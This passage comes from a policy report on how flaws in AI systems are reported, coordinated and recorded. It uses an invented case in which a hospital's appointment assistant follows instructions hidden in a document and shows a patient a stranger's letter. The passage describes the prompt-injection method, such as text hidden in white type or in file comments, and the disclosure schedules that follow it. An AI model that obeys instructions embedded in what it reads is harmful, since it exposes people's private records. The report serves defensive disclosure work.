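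Easier reporting will also bring in more bad reports. *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an article in Argentina's El Destape, reports that specialists expect difficulty filtering out irrelevant reports and see a need for bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. Some of the researchers consulted on FLARE-AI worried about large numbers of reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning. A designer can't work out from this how many staff the institution would need, which probably matters more than the layout of the form.

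### What AI companies accept through their own channels

Many people will report to a company first, and the institution will need companies to have channels for receiving the reports it passes on. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) assessed those channels in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They selected 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and categorised the contents of the 168 policies they found.

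The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Some 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address or something similar. Model developers did much better than the others. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, and 48% addressed AI vulnerabilities explicitly, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. This is a problem for the hospital, whose supplier is an application vendor. The firm that sells an assistant is the most likely to learn of a weakness in it, but such firms are less likely to have a policy that covers it.

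Whether a company accepts a report can depend on how the reporter words it. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 3 of 11 for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The hospital's failure is both a prompt injection and an exposure of someone else's data. A company might refuse a report that described it only as an injection, but would probably accept one that described "access to another patient's letter". The institution's form should therefore record both the technique and the rule that the system broke.

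Companies are least likely to accept reports of safety problems. Piao and colleagues found that only 5% of the companies accepted reports about content safety problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation, although these made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they examined. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so the 41% may overstate how common such problems are, but the gap is still very wide.

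The companies have a reason for this. Google describes abuse risks as often inherent in product features and sends such reports to a separate channel. It excludes jailbreaks from its main programme partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent entirely. OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. This argument has some merit, because a bounty pays for a defect that the company can then fix, and a company that paid for every offensive answer would soon be paying for thousands of variations of the same one.

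Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through dedicated safety channels, even if they don't treat them as vulnerabilities, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. That seems to answer the companies' argument, which is about what to pay for, because a report can be useful without a payment. A report can also be useful when the developer has no fix. The developer may be unable to make its model immune to hidden instructions, but a software firm that knows this can stop its assistant from opening other patients' letters.

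The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and practice has changed since then. OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety bounty to abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. A company may also act on a report about an AI flaw when its policy does not mention AI. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection weakness under such a policy. But researchers deciding whether a flaw is worth writing up cannot count on companies to do this.

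### Users report to the supplier they know

Evidence on where consumers take their complaints is mixed. An older Eurobarometer survey, summarised by EUbusiness, found that most consumers with a problem complain to the retailer, and that most of those who get no satisfactory answer take no further action. In a UK government survey on product safety, 30% of people who had experienced a safety issue or defect said they had contacted the manufacturer and 27% the retailer, so at least 43% contacted neither.

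Neither survey was about AI, and AI users are probably even more likely to turn to the nearest supplier. The buyer of a faulty kettle can read the manufacturer's name on the base, whereas the hospital's assistant most likely carries only the hospital's name. The hospital's complaints desk will therefore receive the report, whether or not it was set up to do so. If the clerk there apologises for a "privacy error" and closes the file, the Eurobarometer finding suggests that most patients will not take the complaint further.

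Users sometimes reach a developer by complaining in public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recounts how an OpenAI model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Enough users posted about this behavior on social media for OpenAI to notice. The paper proposes a more dependable version, in which people who interact with a particular system report harm to a standing channel and somebody looks for patterns across the reports. Fifty similar accounts of a strange answer in a week are harder to dismiss than one. The hospital's patient, however, is unlikely to post a photograph of someone else's medical letter, and should not have to do so to get the problem noticed.

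Deployers must therefore forward what users tell them. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass relevant reports on to the model's provider or disclose which AI services they use, so that researchers can approach the provider themselves. The second option may suit a researcher, but it asks too much of a patient. Each deployer in the chain should send the next one:

- the user's account in the user's own words, since a clerk's summary may leave out the odd detail that turns out to matter;
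- the time, and a session identifier with which the next company can find the log;
- the product and version, and the model if the deployer knows it;
- what the deployer has already done, and whom else it has told.

The letter itself should stay at the hospital, because the software firm can investigate without reading it. The hospital should also give the patient a reference number and a link to the institution's own form. The patient can then report directly if the hospital does nothing, and can add to the existing record instead of starting another.

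### Anonymity

A reporter may want to stay anonymous for fear of an employer, a supplier or embarrassment. The first version of FLARE-AI required contact details, but after the consultation its designers made them optional while still encouraging people to give them. An anonymous reporter is hard to question, and the coordinator cannot agree a publication date with someone it cannot contact. A case number and a password would partly solve this by letting the reporter return to the record and answer questions without giving a name.

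A report can still reveal who sent it when the name is left off. In the hospital's case, only one patient saw that letter, so the hospital can identify the patient from the description. The institution should warn people about this before they report. It could also withhold the description from a company that the reporter names as a threat, though that would slow the investigation.

Confidential reporting, in which the institution knows the reporter's name but the companies do not, will often work better than full anonymity. For example, an engineer at the software firm who believes that the assistant has access to far too many files could answer technical questions, and the institution could check that she is in a position to know, without her manager finding out. The institution would need rules on who may see her name and when to delete it. FLARE-AI's design includes scrambled identifiers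 for reporters and a scan of free text for personal details, which helps when people withhold their name but mention their job title. Companies that report under a legal duty cannot be anonymous to the authority, because it needs to know who has complied.

### Safe harbour for researchers

A researcher testing the hospital's assistant might plant harmless hidden instructions in a document and see whether the assistant follows them. An attacker would do much the same. The researcher could lose her account for breaking the terms of service, and the law may not distinguish her from the attacker. The disclose.io project, which publishes model disclosure policies, explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* that most anti-hacking laws are older than the idea of hacking for good.

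Companies can fill some of this gap by making promises to researchers. The bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard promise for AI research in January 2026, described in Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, not take legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

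That limit matters when several companies are involved in one product. If the software firm adopted the promise, the researcher could test the assistant without fear of action by the firm. But her instructions would also pass through the developer's model and might access the hospital's records, and neither the developer nor the hospital would have promised anything. The firm would owe her support if either took action against her, which would be useful but would not give her immunity.

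Many policies make no such promise. Among those that Piao and colleagues collected, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour clause, but only 18% of the others did. Many of the policies also told researchers to obey all applicable laws without naming any, which does little to help a researcher who is unsure whether a particular test is legal.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a stronger version that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, since a researcher without an account cannot continue even if nobody sues. In return, researchers would have to follow published rules of engagement, disclose responsibly and not take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that she had met these conditions, so the protection would not be blanket immunity. Developers could already offer most of this by contract,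 without a new law.

Legislators have so far done little to protect security research that uses AI as a tool. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post by disclose.io, examines ten American state bills on frontier AI and finds that none contains a safe harbour for such research. The bills regulate developers, so they do not make the research a crime. But Michigan's bill, for example, counts a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks that large developers must plan for. A developer with that duty may well block any account whose activity looks like an attack, including a researcher's. Exemptions in American copyright law allow some research on protected systems, but they do not prevent a company from closing an account.

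Contracts cannot fully protect the researcher, because a company cannot bind a prosecutor or the patient whose letter a test exposes. The institution could still improve on separate promises by requiring every member to sign the same safe harbour text. If the hospital, the software firm and the developer had all signed it, the researcher would need to read only one set of rules, and no member could take action against her for a test that another had authorised. The text should also cover people who find a flaw by accident, as the patient did, without requiring them to prove good faith.

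### The hospital's form, filled in

Suppose the patient follows the hospital's link and completes a form modelled on FLARE-AI. The answers below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | The patient's answer | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | Yes | None |
| Could someone with bad intent use this? | No | The software firm changes this to "yes" |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No | None |
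| Reporter | Case number only | The hospital adds a contact in its records office |
| System | The hospital's appointment assistant; model unknown | The software firm adds the product version, the model and its version |
| Type | Real-world incident | Security incident |
| Description | "I was moving my appointment and it showed me a letter to somebody else." | The software firm adds that a document contained hidden instructions |
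| Impact | Loss of privacy | The hospital confirms one person affected and checks for others |
| Time | Tuesday morning, about twenty to eleven | The hospital adds the exact time and the session identifier |
| Already public? | No | None |

Two of the patient's answers, though honest, would still misdirect the report. The patient has no reason to suspect an attacker, so they answer "no" to the question about bad intent. The form then files the event as an ordinary incident, skips the questions about attacks, and may not suggest security coordinators as recipients. A "don't know" option would prevent this if the institution's staff treated it as a reason to look further. Staff would also need to be able to change the report's type later.

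The unknown model is the more serious problem. FLARE-AI suggests developers based on the model the reporter names, and the patient cannot name one. The hospital may not know the model either, because its contract is with the software firm. Until the firm names the model, the report cannot reach the developer. Longpre and colleagues say the system does not yet support flaws that spread through a supply chain, including through one company's reliance on another's programming interface.

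## Passing a report to everyone affected and disclosing it

Once the software firm has named the model, the institution can contact its developer. But other developers' models may follow the same hidden instructions, and dozens of products may contain those models. A coordinator has to find the companies responsible for these models and products, get them to act, and decide when to tell the public. Software coordinators have done this work for decades, and *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) is a standard reference for it. The same steps apply to AI, although most take more work.

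### Eight steps from report to publication

The coordinator first acknowledges the report and tells the reporter when to expect more news. A report about an AI system may well come from someone who has never heard of an embargo, so the acknowledgement should ask them, in plain words, to keep the details private for now. This is also the time to stop any continuing harm. For example, the hospital can switch off the assistant's access to letters on the first day, before anyone knows why it opened the wrong one.

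The coordinator next tries to reproduce the flaw. An ordinary software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps on the same version, but a model can respond differently to the same input. If a flaw appears with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flaw that occurs once in 20 attempts on average has a 64% chance of appearing in 20 tries. One that occurs once in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred tries, and the coordinator would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Five failed attempts with the reporter's document therefore don't justify closing the case.

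Reproducing a problem may also require the developer's help. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the CVE system deals with publicly available software, so people can share and inspect the vulnerable part. Companies, however, often keep their models and data confidential. In the hospital's case, the coordinator would need a test copy of the assistant filled with invented patient records, which only the software firm could supply.

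The coordinator then merges duplicates, so that the developer doesn't receive the same complaint ten times. Two reports about ordinary software usually describe the same flaw if they point to the same piece of code, but a model's behaviour has no such location. Instructions hidden in white text and instructions hidden in a file's comments may exploit the same weakness, while two patients who each saw a stranger's letter may have encountered different weaknesses, if hidden instructions caused the first incident and a mix-up in the records caused the second. A workable test for duplicates is whether the same change would stop both problems. Nobody knows the answer at first, so the coordinator should link suspected duplicates and keep each report intact in case it has to separate them later.

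Duplicates are a growing burden because AI tools now produce so many reports about ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, expects these tools to speed up the already rapid growth in reported flaws. She thinks some of the tools find valid flaws and others find things of less value. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject in July, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). If the same analysts handle both these reports and AI incident reports, a patient's report will have to wait behind the tools' output.

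A software coordinator finds out who else is affected by looking for products that contain the faulty component. An AI coordinator must also test for the flaw in models that share no component with the one where it was found. Bieringer and colleagues observe that weaknesses in AI are generally independent of the model, so an attack that tampers with a model's input may affect any model that takes that kind of input. Testing a dozen popular models is fairly quick, but tracing the products built on them takes longer because companies often do not disclose which model they use.

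The coordinator should notify all affected developers on the same day, since early notice would give one an advantage over its rivals. Each developer needs enough detail to reproduce the flaw, whereas deployers mainly need to know how to protect themselves. The coordinator also proposes a publication date, and the parties agree on an embargo. One company can easily end the secrecy for all of them. For example, if a developer announces that its model no longer obeys instructions in file comments, anyone can try the same attack on its competitors' models. Agreements among several companies are complicated enough that *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) develops a separate protocol for disclosure involving many parties.

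An embargo keeps the method of attack secret, but the hospital must still tell the person whose letter the patient saw, and companies must still meet any legal deadline for reporting.

While the embargo lasts, the coordinator tracks what each company has done. NIST's *Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (2023) cover communicating both remediation, which removes a flaw, and mitigation, which reduces the risk from it. An AI flaw may have no patch, so the coordinator will often have only mitigations to record. The developer might train its model to ignore most hidden instructions, and the software firm might stop the assistant from opening any letter that does not belong to the patient using it. The firm's restriction protects other patients' letters even if the model follows a hidden instruction, so the coordinator should ask both the developer and the deployers what they have changed.

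Finally, the coordinator publishes a notice that names the affected models and versions, explains the risk, and gives a CVE identifier if the flaw qualifies for one. For an AI flaw, the notice should also give the test date, the number of attempts, and how many of them produced the behaviour. A developer can change a model on its own servers without customers installing anything, so a test result from March may no longer hold in June.

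### The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center

Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel, writing for Stanford CRFM, call flaws that also occur in similar systems "transferable". Their post introduces *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper that proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would receive standardised reports and route them to everyone with a role in reducing the risk, including data providers, developers, model hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

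Part of the case for the Center is that, according to Longpre and Appel, many researchers do not report the flaws they find, and others tell one developer and overlook the rest. Even a conscientious reporter cannot list every company that needs to know, because some well-known products use developers' models without the public knowing. Publishing the flaw would alert all of these companies, but it would also alert attackers. FLARE-AI leaves the reporter to choose the recipients, whereas the Center would choose them itself, using information it could gather over many cases.

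This argument is persuasive, but Longpre and Appel say only that flaws "often" transfer, without giving a rate. If most flaws turned out to affect a single model, the Center would spend much of its time forwarding reports that people could have sent directly. The paper also has co-authors from organisations with an interest in the outcome. HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell reporting platforms, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs the CERT Coordination Center. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but these organisations might also expect to get work from it.

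Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a coordinated process for algorithmic flaws, including those unrelated to security. Bieringer and colleagues call for an independent third party to oversee reports of AI security incidents, partly because it is often unclear who owns a vulnerability, as in the hospital's case. A coordinator can at least get the three organisations to discuss the same report.

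### The CERT Coordination Center's experience with AI

The closest existing equivalent is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). In 2014 and 2015 it studied internet-connected devices, whose makers were also new to security reports, and its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* later extended the findings to AI. Many new suppliers are surprised to receive a vulnerability report. CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance, and its staff often have to repeat decades of old arguments about disclosure with them.

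Some of the difficulties are technical. An analyst can see a model's inputs and outputs, but even the people who built it may not understand the operations in between. A company that builds someone else's model into its product may be unable to examine the model for weaknesses, and may depend on a particular version, which makes updates harder. CERT/CC also found that people in AI had more varied expectations than other suppliers did, and that it was not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability meant. This matters for embargoes, which in ordinary software normally end with a fix.

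In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Carnegie Mellon University announced that the team would analyse, respond to and lead research on threats and security incidents arising from AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSAC: Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, it was partly operational that August and fully operational by October. It concentrated on systems used in defence and national security. Its definition of a vulnerability included ordinary software flaws, weaknesses to attacks designed for machine learning, and flaws that allow a combined attack on software and machine learning.

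CERT/CC and AISIRT now handle AI reports together. Reports, including those from FLARE-AI, arrive through CERT/CC's web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). According to Carnegie Mellon University, if a report warrants disclosure, the teams contact the affected developers, suppliers and companies that build the model into other products. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes.

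This is very close to what the hospital's case requires. But the university gives no figures for AI reports received, companies notified or flaws fixed, so it is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. AISIRT's definition also covers only security, so a report that the assistant had told a patient to stop taking a medicine, with no attacker involved, would fit it poorly.

### Gold Eagle

The US government opened a much larger clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It handles software vulnerabilities, many of which AI tools have found. Although the order that created it uses the term "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", handling flaws in AI models is a different task.

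President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with voluntary help from the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants did not duplicate each other's work. It was also to confirm the findings and set priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14 and said it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities.

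Gold Eagle is housed in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate companies, with no power to make them fix anything. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day.

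Accounts differ on whether reports go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, written soon after the launch, says that anyone can report through VINCE, anonymously or by name, and that VINCE then refers the report to Gold Eagle. CISA described the reverse order in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. There, Gold Eagle is an additional reporting channel that checks submissions and removes duplicates, and submissions that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Either way, software does the first sorting, CERT/CC's analysts receive the remaining reports, and companies and researchers discuss the case in VINCE.

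Suppose a programming error let the hospital's assistant open every patient's letters. An AI tool could find the error in the software firm's code, the firm could patch it, and Gold Eagle might handle the report. But the model's tendency to obey instructions in documents has no faulty line of code to patch. The coordinator has to measure it over many attempts on several companies' models, and Gold Eagle's published description does not provide for that work.

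CISA probably already has the legal authority to accept reports of some AI flaws. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, published by CISA, cites a law that lets the agency receive information about security vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure. The law defines such a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. Hidden instructions that get past a hospital's privacy controls could plausibly fit this definition, so CISA could accept a report of them through VINCE. A biased or medically dangerous answer would usually fall outside it.

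### What experts doubt about Gold Eagle

The best-supported objection is that companies already know about more flaws than they can fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that coordination does not supply the engineers or maintenance time that repairs require. He notes that federal agencies are missing the compulsory deadlines in CISA's catalogue of flaws under active attack, which has more than 1,600 entries. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosure, reports that 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs reported through Anthropic's disclosure programme had been patched. She adds that Anthropic had not updated its public dashboard since May, so more may have been patched, but the gap is very large.

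Moussouris still sees a use for a clearinghouse that confirms findings, removes duplicates and routes fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concerns about validation were a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris thinks validation is still largely human work. If she is right, better software won't clear the queue without enough analysts. She doubts that CERT/CC has the money for them, and reports could wait weeks or months if that doesn't change.

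The limits of coordinating searches are less disputed. Researchers outside the scheme will keep searching wherever they like and reporting directly to the people who maintain the software, so Gold Eagle can stop only its own participants from duplicating work. Setting priorities centrally also has limits, since a hospital and a bank may need to apply the same patches in a different order. Supporters of a government role reply that what officials know about hostile governments and criminal gangs could help a company decide which flaw to fix first, even if the company makes the final decision.

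The choice of the Treasury is also contentious. Part of the reason for the arrangement is that large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can search for software flaws on its own. But Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination depends on trust, which researchers and suppliers have built with CERT/CC over decades and do not have with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and its relationships with industry. CISA responds that it helps to run the clearinghouse, and that Gold Eagle adds to existing private work without replacing it.

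Some of that private work is very new. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat each launched a coordination project within a few weeks of Gold Eagle. Lorenc, whose company runs one of these projects, expects to work with the government and foresees a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order. Stamos also has a commercial interest, since Corridor sells security for AI-written code, and Moussouris advises organisations on disclosure. Companies in this market could lose business to a free public service, though that is no reason to dismiss their views.

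Any institution of this kind would hold a database of unfixed flaws, which would be extremely useful to an attacker, who could break into one system instead of a thousand. Officials told The Record at the launch that they were building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks. The proposed institution could reduce the danger by storing working attack prompts separately from the rest of each report and deleting them when nobody needs them.

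Gold Eagle was operating by late summer, but there was little public evidence of results. Writing on Mondaq before the end of September, the law firm Wiley described it as still ramping up. CISA's guidance was to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure and existing channels for active incidents. Wiley also warned that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some liability when they share threat information, was due to expire on September 30. A senior official had told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Wiley saw widespread support for renewing the law. The institution should not depend on one temporary law. It could put its main confidentiality promises in its members' contracts, although a contract cannot replace every legal protection.

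### Fixed deadlines, flaws without a fix, and denials

Coordinators disagree about how firm a publication date should be. By default, CERT/CC has long published 45 days after first contacting the supplier, while Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. A fixed period treats every company alike and gives a slow one a reason to hurry. A negotiated period can allow for a developer that must retrain a model or a hospital that can't interrupt its appointments. CERT/CC says there is no single right answer.

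Recent figures have weakened the case for long embargoes. Google Cloud cites a finding by its security company Mandiant that the average time to exploit a vulnerability has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists. Keeping a flaw from the public does little good if attackers already have it. However, this average leaves out the many flaws that attackers never exploit. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that AI can turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack within minutes, so publishing too early has become more dangerous too.

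A sensible compromise is a fixed default embargo period that the coordinator can change for stated reasons. The coordinator might extend it once for a company that has a plan with dates and has already given its customers a way to protect themselves. It should end the embargo early if attacks begin or the details leak. For AI, the period should be long enough for deployers to put a protective measure in place, because a complete fix may never come.

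The lack of a complete fix also makes publication controversial. A developer may argue that describing hidden instructions will only teach more people to write them, and that this risk will persist because no patch is coming. But if the description is withheld, deployers cannot protect their users, and attackers may discover the method anyway. The case for publishing depends largely on whether deployers can act on the information. The software firm can act on an early warning even if the model remains vulnerable. If a particular wording makes a model explain how to produce a poison, deployers may have no comparable defence, and the case for withholding details is much stronger.

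The coordinator can often publish part of what it knows. For example, it could warn that text in uploaded documents can make certain models disclose other people's records, and advise deployers to limit access. It would send the exact wording of that text only to developers and approved testers. A skilled attacker could still work out a version of the attack, but others would find it harder to copy.

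A developer may also deny that the behaviour is a flaw. It might say that the model followed the document's instructions, and that the software firm should not have given the model access to the letters. The firm could reply that it relied on the developer's claims about safety. If the coordinator can reproduce the behaviour and deployers need to protect themselves, it should warn them without waiting to settle the dispute, and print the developer's objection beside its own findings. An adjudication panel could rule on the dispute later.

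Sometimes the denial will be correct. If every model obeys the document, but only this assistant has access to the wrong letters, the warning should be about the assistant, and publishing a list of "vulnerable" models would mislead people. The coordinator should therefore show the developer its evidence before publication, and correct the notice if the developer finds a mistake.

A coordinator's deadline also achieves little when the company has no process for acting on a report. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, is meant to help organisations set up programmes for receiving reports. Moussouris objects that it omits the international standard on how a company handles a report internally. The institution could require its members to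 name someone with the authority to order a repair, since a company could satisfy a weaker rule by setting up a mailbox that nobody acts on.

### A schedule for the hospital's case

In the invented schedule below, the coordinator finds that models from three developers, A, B and C, follow the hidden instructions. Developer A supplies the hospital's model. Developer C does not answer. The coordinator's default embargo lasts 45 days from the day it notifies the developers.

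| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, October 13, 2026 | The patient's report arrives. The coordinator acknowledges it and contacts the hospital, which switches off the assistant's access to letters. |
| Wednesday, October 14 | The hospital tells the person whose letter the patient saw. |
| Tuesday, October 20 | The software firm finds the hidden instructions in its logs, names Developer A's model and sends the coordinator a test copy with invented patients. |
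| Thursday, October 22 | The coordinator runs the document 400 times on each of 12 models. Three of them disclose a stranger's letter: A's in 31 runs, B's in 12 and C's in 88. |
| Friday, October 23 | The coordinator notifies all three developers and proposes to publish on Monday, December 7. |
| Tuesday, October 27 | A and B confirm receipt and accept the date. |
| Friday, October 30 | The coordinator tries C again, through its security address, its public form and a service that hosts its model. |
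| Friday, November 6 | The coordinator makes a third attempt and warns C that silence will not delay publication. It privately advises the deployers it can identify, including C's customers, to restrict what their assistants may open. |
| Monday, November 16 | A releases an updated model, which discloses a letter in 2 of 400 runs. The software firm confirms that its assistant can now open only the current patient's letters. |
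| Monday, November 30 | B has a date for its own update and asks for another week. The coordinator agrees and moves publication to December 14. |
| Monday, December 14 | The coordinator publishes its notice without the exact wording of the hidden instructions. |
| Monday, March 15, 2027 | The coordinator repeats its tests and decides whether to publish the wording. |

The November advice matters most for C's customers, who have no update to wait for. The coordinator can describe the protective measure without revealing the wording, and deployers can apply the measure whichever model they use. Some of C's customers will still hear nothing until December, because nobody outside C has a full list of them. This is a reason to give B one extra week rather than two months.

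The notice would list C's model among those affected, with the test result and the dates of the three attempts to reach the company. It should say that C "has not responded", without guessing why. C may have ignored the messages, or they may have gone to an address nobody reads. If C replied on December 10, the coordinator would send it the evidence and add its statement to the notice, but would still publish on December 14. If attackers began using the trick in November, the coordinator would publish the protective advice the same day, even though B had not finished its update.

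## Keeping records of vulnerabilities and incidents

Suppose a second clinic reports a stranger's letter months after the coordinator has published its notice. The institution's staff will recognise the problem only if somebody recorded the hospital's case where they can find it. They need both the vulnerability register and the incident catalogue. Each register entry describes what could go wrong in which product, and somebody has to update it until the product is safe. Each catalogue entry describes what happened, when and to whom.

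Weaknesses and events need separate records because people use them for different purposes. A software firm checking its own product needs to know which versions have the weakness and how to fix it, but doesn't need the patient's account. Someone measuring how often assistants disclose letters needs to count events. If staff kept only one file per weakness, fifty events with the same cause would look like one, while one file per event would leave them with fifty copies of the technical description, some of which they would probably forget to update.

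In the hospital's case, the institution would open one incident entry and two vulnerability entries, because the software firm and the developers each have something different to fix. The entry numbers below are invented.

| | Incident I-204 | Vulnerability V-31 | Vulnerability V-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A patient saw another patient's letter | The assistant can open any patient's letter | The model obeys instructions in documents it reads |
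| Product | The appointment assistant at one hospital | The software firm's assistant, in every version before the November fix | Models from Developers A, B and C |
| Evidence | The patient's account and the session log | The assistant's access settings | Test results, with the date and number of runs |
| Status | Closed | Fixed | Open; A's updated model still disclosed a letter in 2 of 400 runs |
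| Links | V-31 and V-32 contributed | Contributed to I-204 | Contributed to I-204 |

Each link should show how the entries are related and how sure the staff are. When the second clinic's report comes in, staff can mark its letter as a suspected case of V-31. If the cause turns out to be a mix-up in the clinic's own files, they remove the link without changing either entry. When Developer B releases its update, staff can also follow the links from V-32 to every incident that vulnerability contributed to, and ask those deployers whether the problem has stopped.

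### How a vulnerability gets a CVE identifier

The CVE list is the best-established record of vulnerabilities, and the institution should use CVE numbers wherever they exist. More than 530 organisations can assign them, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products, and others are coordinators, researchers and bug bounty companies.

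The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) set out how vulnerabilities get CVE numbers. Anyone who wants a number first asks the authority whose remit fits best, usually the product's supplier, which has the right of first refusal. The authority decides whether the problem is a vulnerability, which normally requires some effect on security, such as giving an attacker more access. If it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign a number anyway so that people can discuss the problem under one name. Problems that can be fixed independently of each other should get separate numbers. After disclosing the vulnerability, the authority has 72 hours to publish the record.

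A supplier may not want a vulnerability in its product to be given a number. If the vulnerability is already public and the supplier refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides and can direct another authority to assign a number. If the vulnerability is still secret, the person requesting the number has to use the programme's dispute procedure. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and include the type of vulnerability, a description and a public reference. It does not have to include a fix, so AI vulnerabilities that have no fix can still be recorded.

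The type usually comes from a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which classifies the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. It already has a class for prompt injection, CWE-1427. A record reproduced by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, applies that class to a vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for writing software. The record lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, plus two later ranges, so an administrator can quickly check whether the company's copy is among them.

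### What a severity score measures

Most records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Vectra AI's *CVE explained* notes that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains CVSS. A scorer judges how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, whether a user must take part, and how badly the attack affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula then converts these judgments into the score.

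Those judgements could lead two analysts to give the attack on the hospital's assistant different severity ratings without either making an obvious mistake. Suppose both use version 3.1 of the system and agree that the attack works over the internet, needs no account and exposes highly confidential data. One thinks the attack is easy and that the patient's ordinary use of the assistant doesn't count as taking part, so her score is 7.5, or "high". The other thinks the attack is difficult, because the model follows the instructions in only some runs, and counts the patient as taking part, so his score is 5.3, or "medium".

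A US government audit suggests that such disagreements are common. In the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), evaluators who scored vulnerabilities independently were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that somebody double-checks every score, so the figure may exaggerate the disagreement among specialists. The institution should still record the judgements behind each score, and who made them, along with the score itself.

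### Where the CVE system fits AI, and where it strains

The CVE system works well for flaws in the software around a model. For example, Bieringer and colleagues cite CVE-2023-25661, a flaw in the widely used model-building library TensorFlow, as a vulnerability that could affect AI systems. In an example from NVIDIA, malicious code runs while a program is loading a model, usually because the file format or loading program is insecure. Changing the format removes the danger, so any CVE identifier belongs to the loading software.

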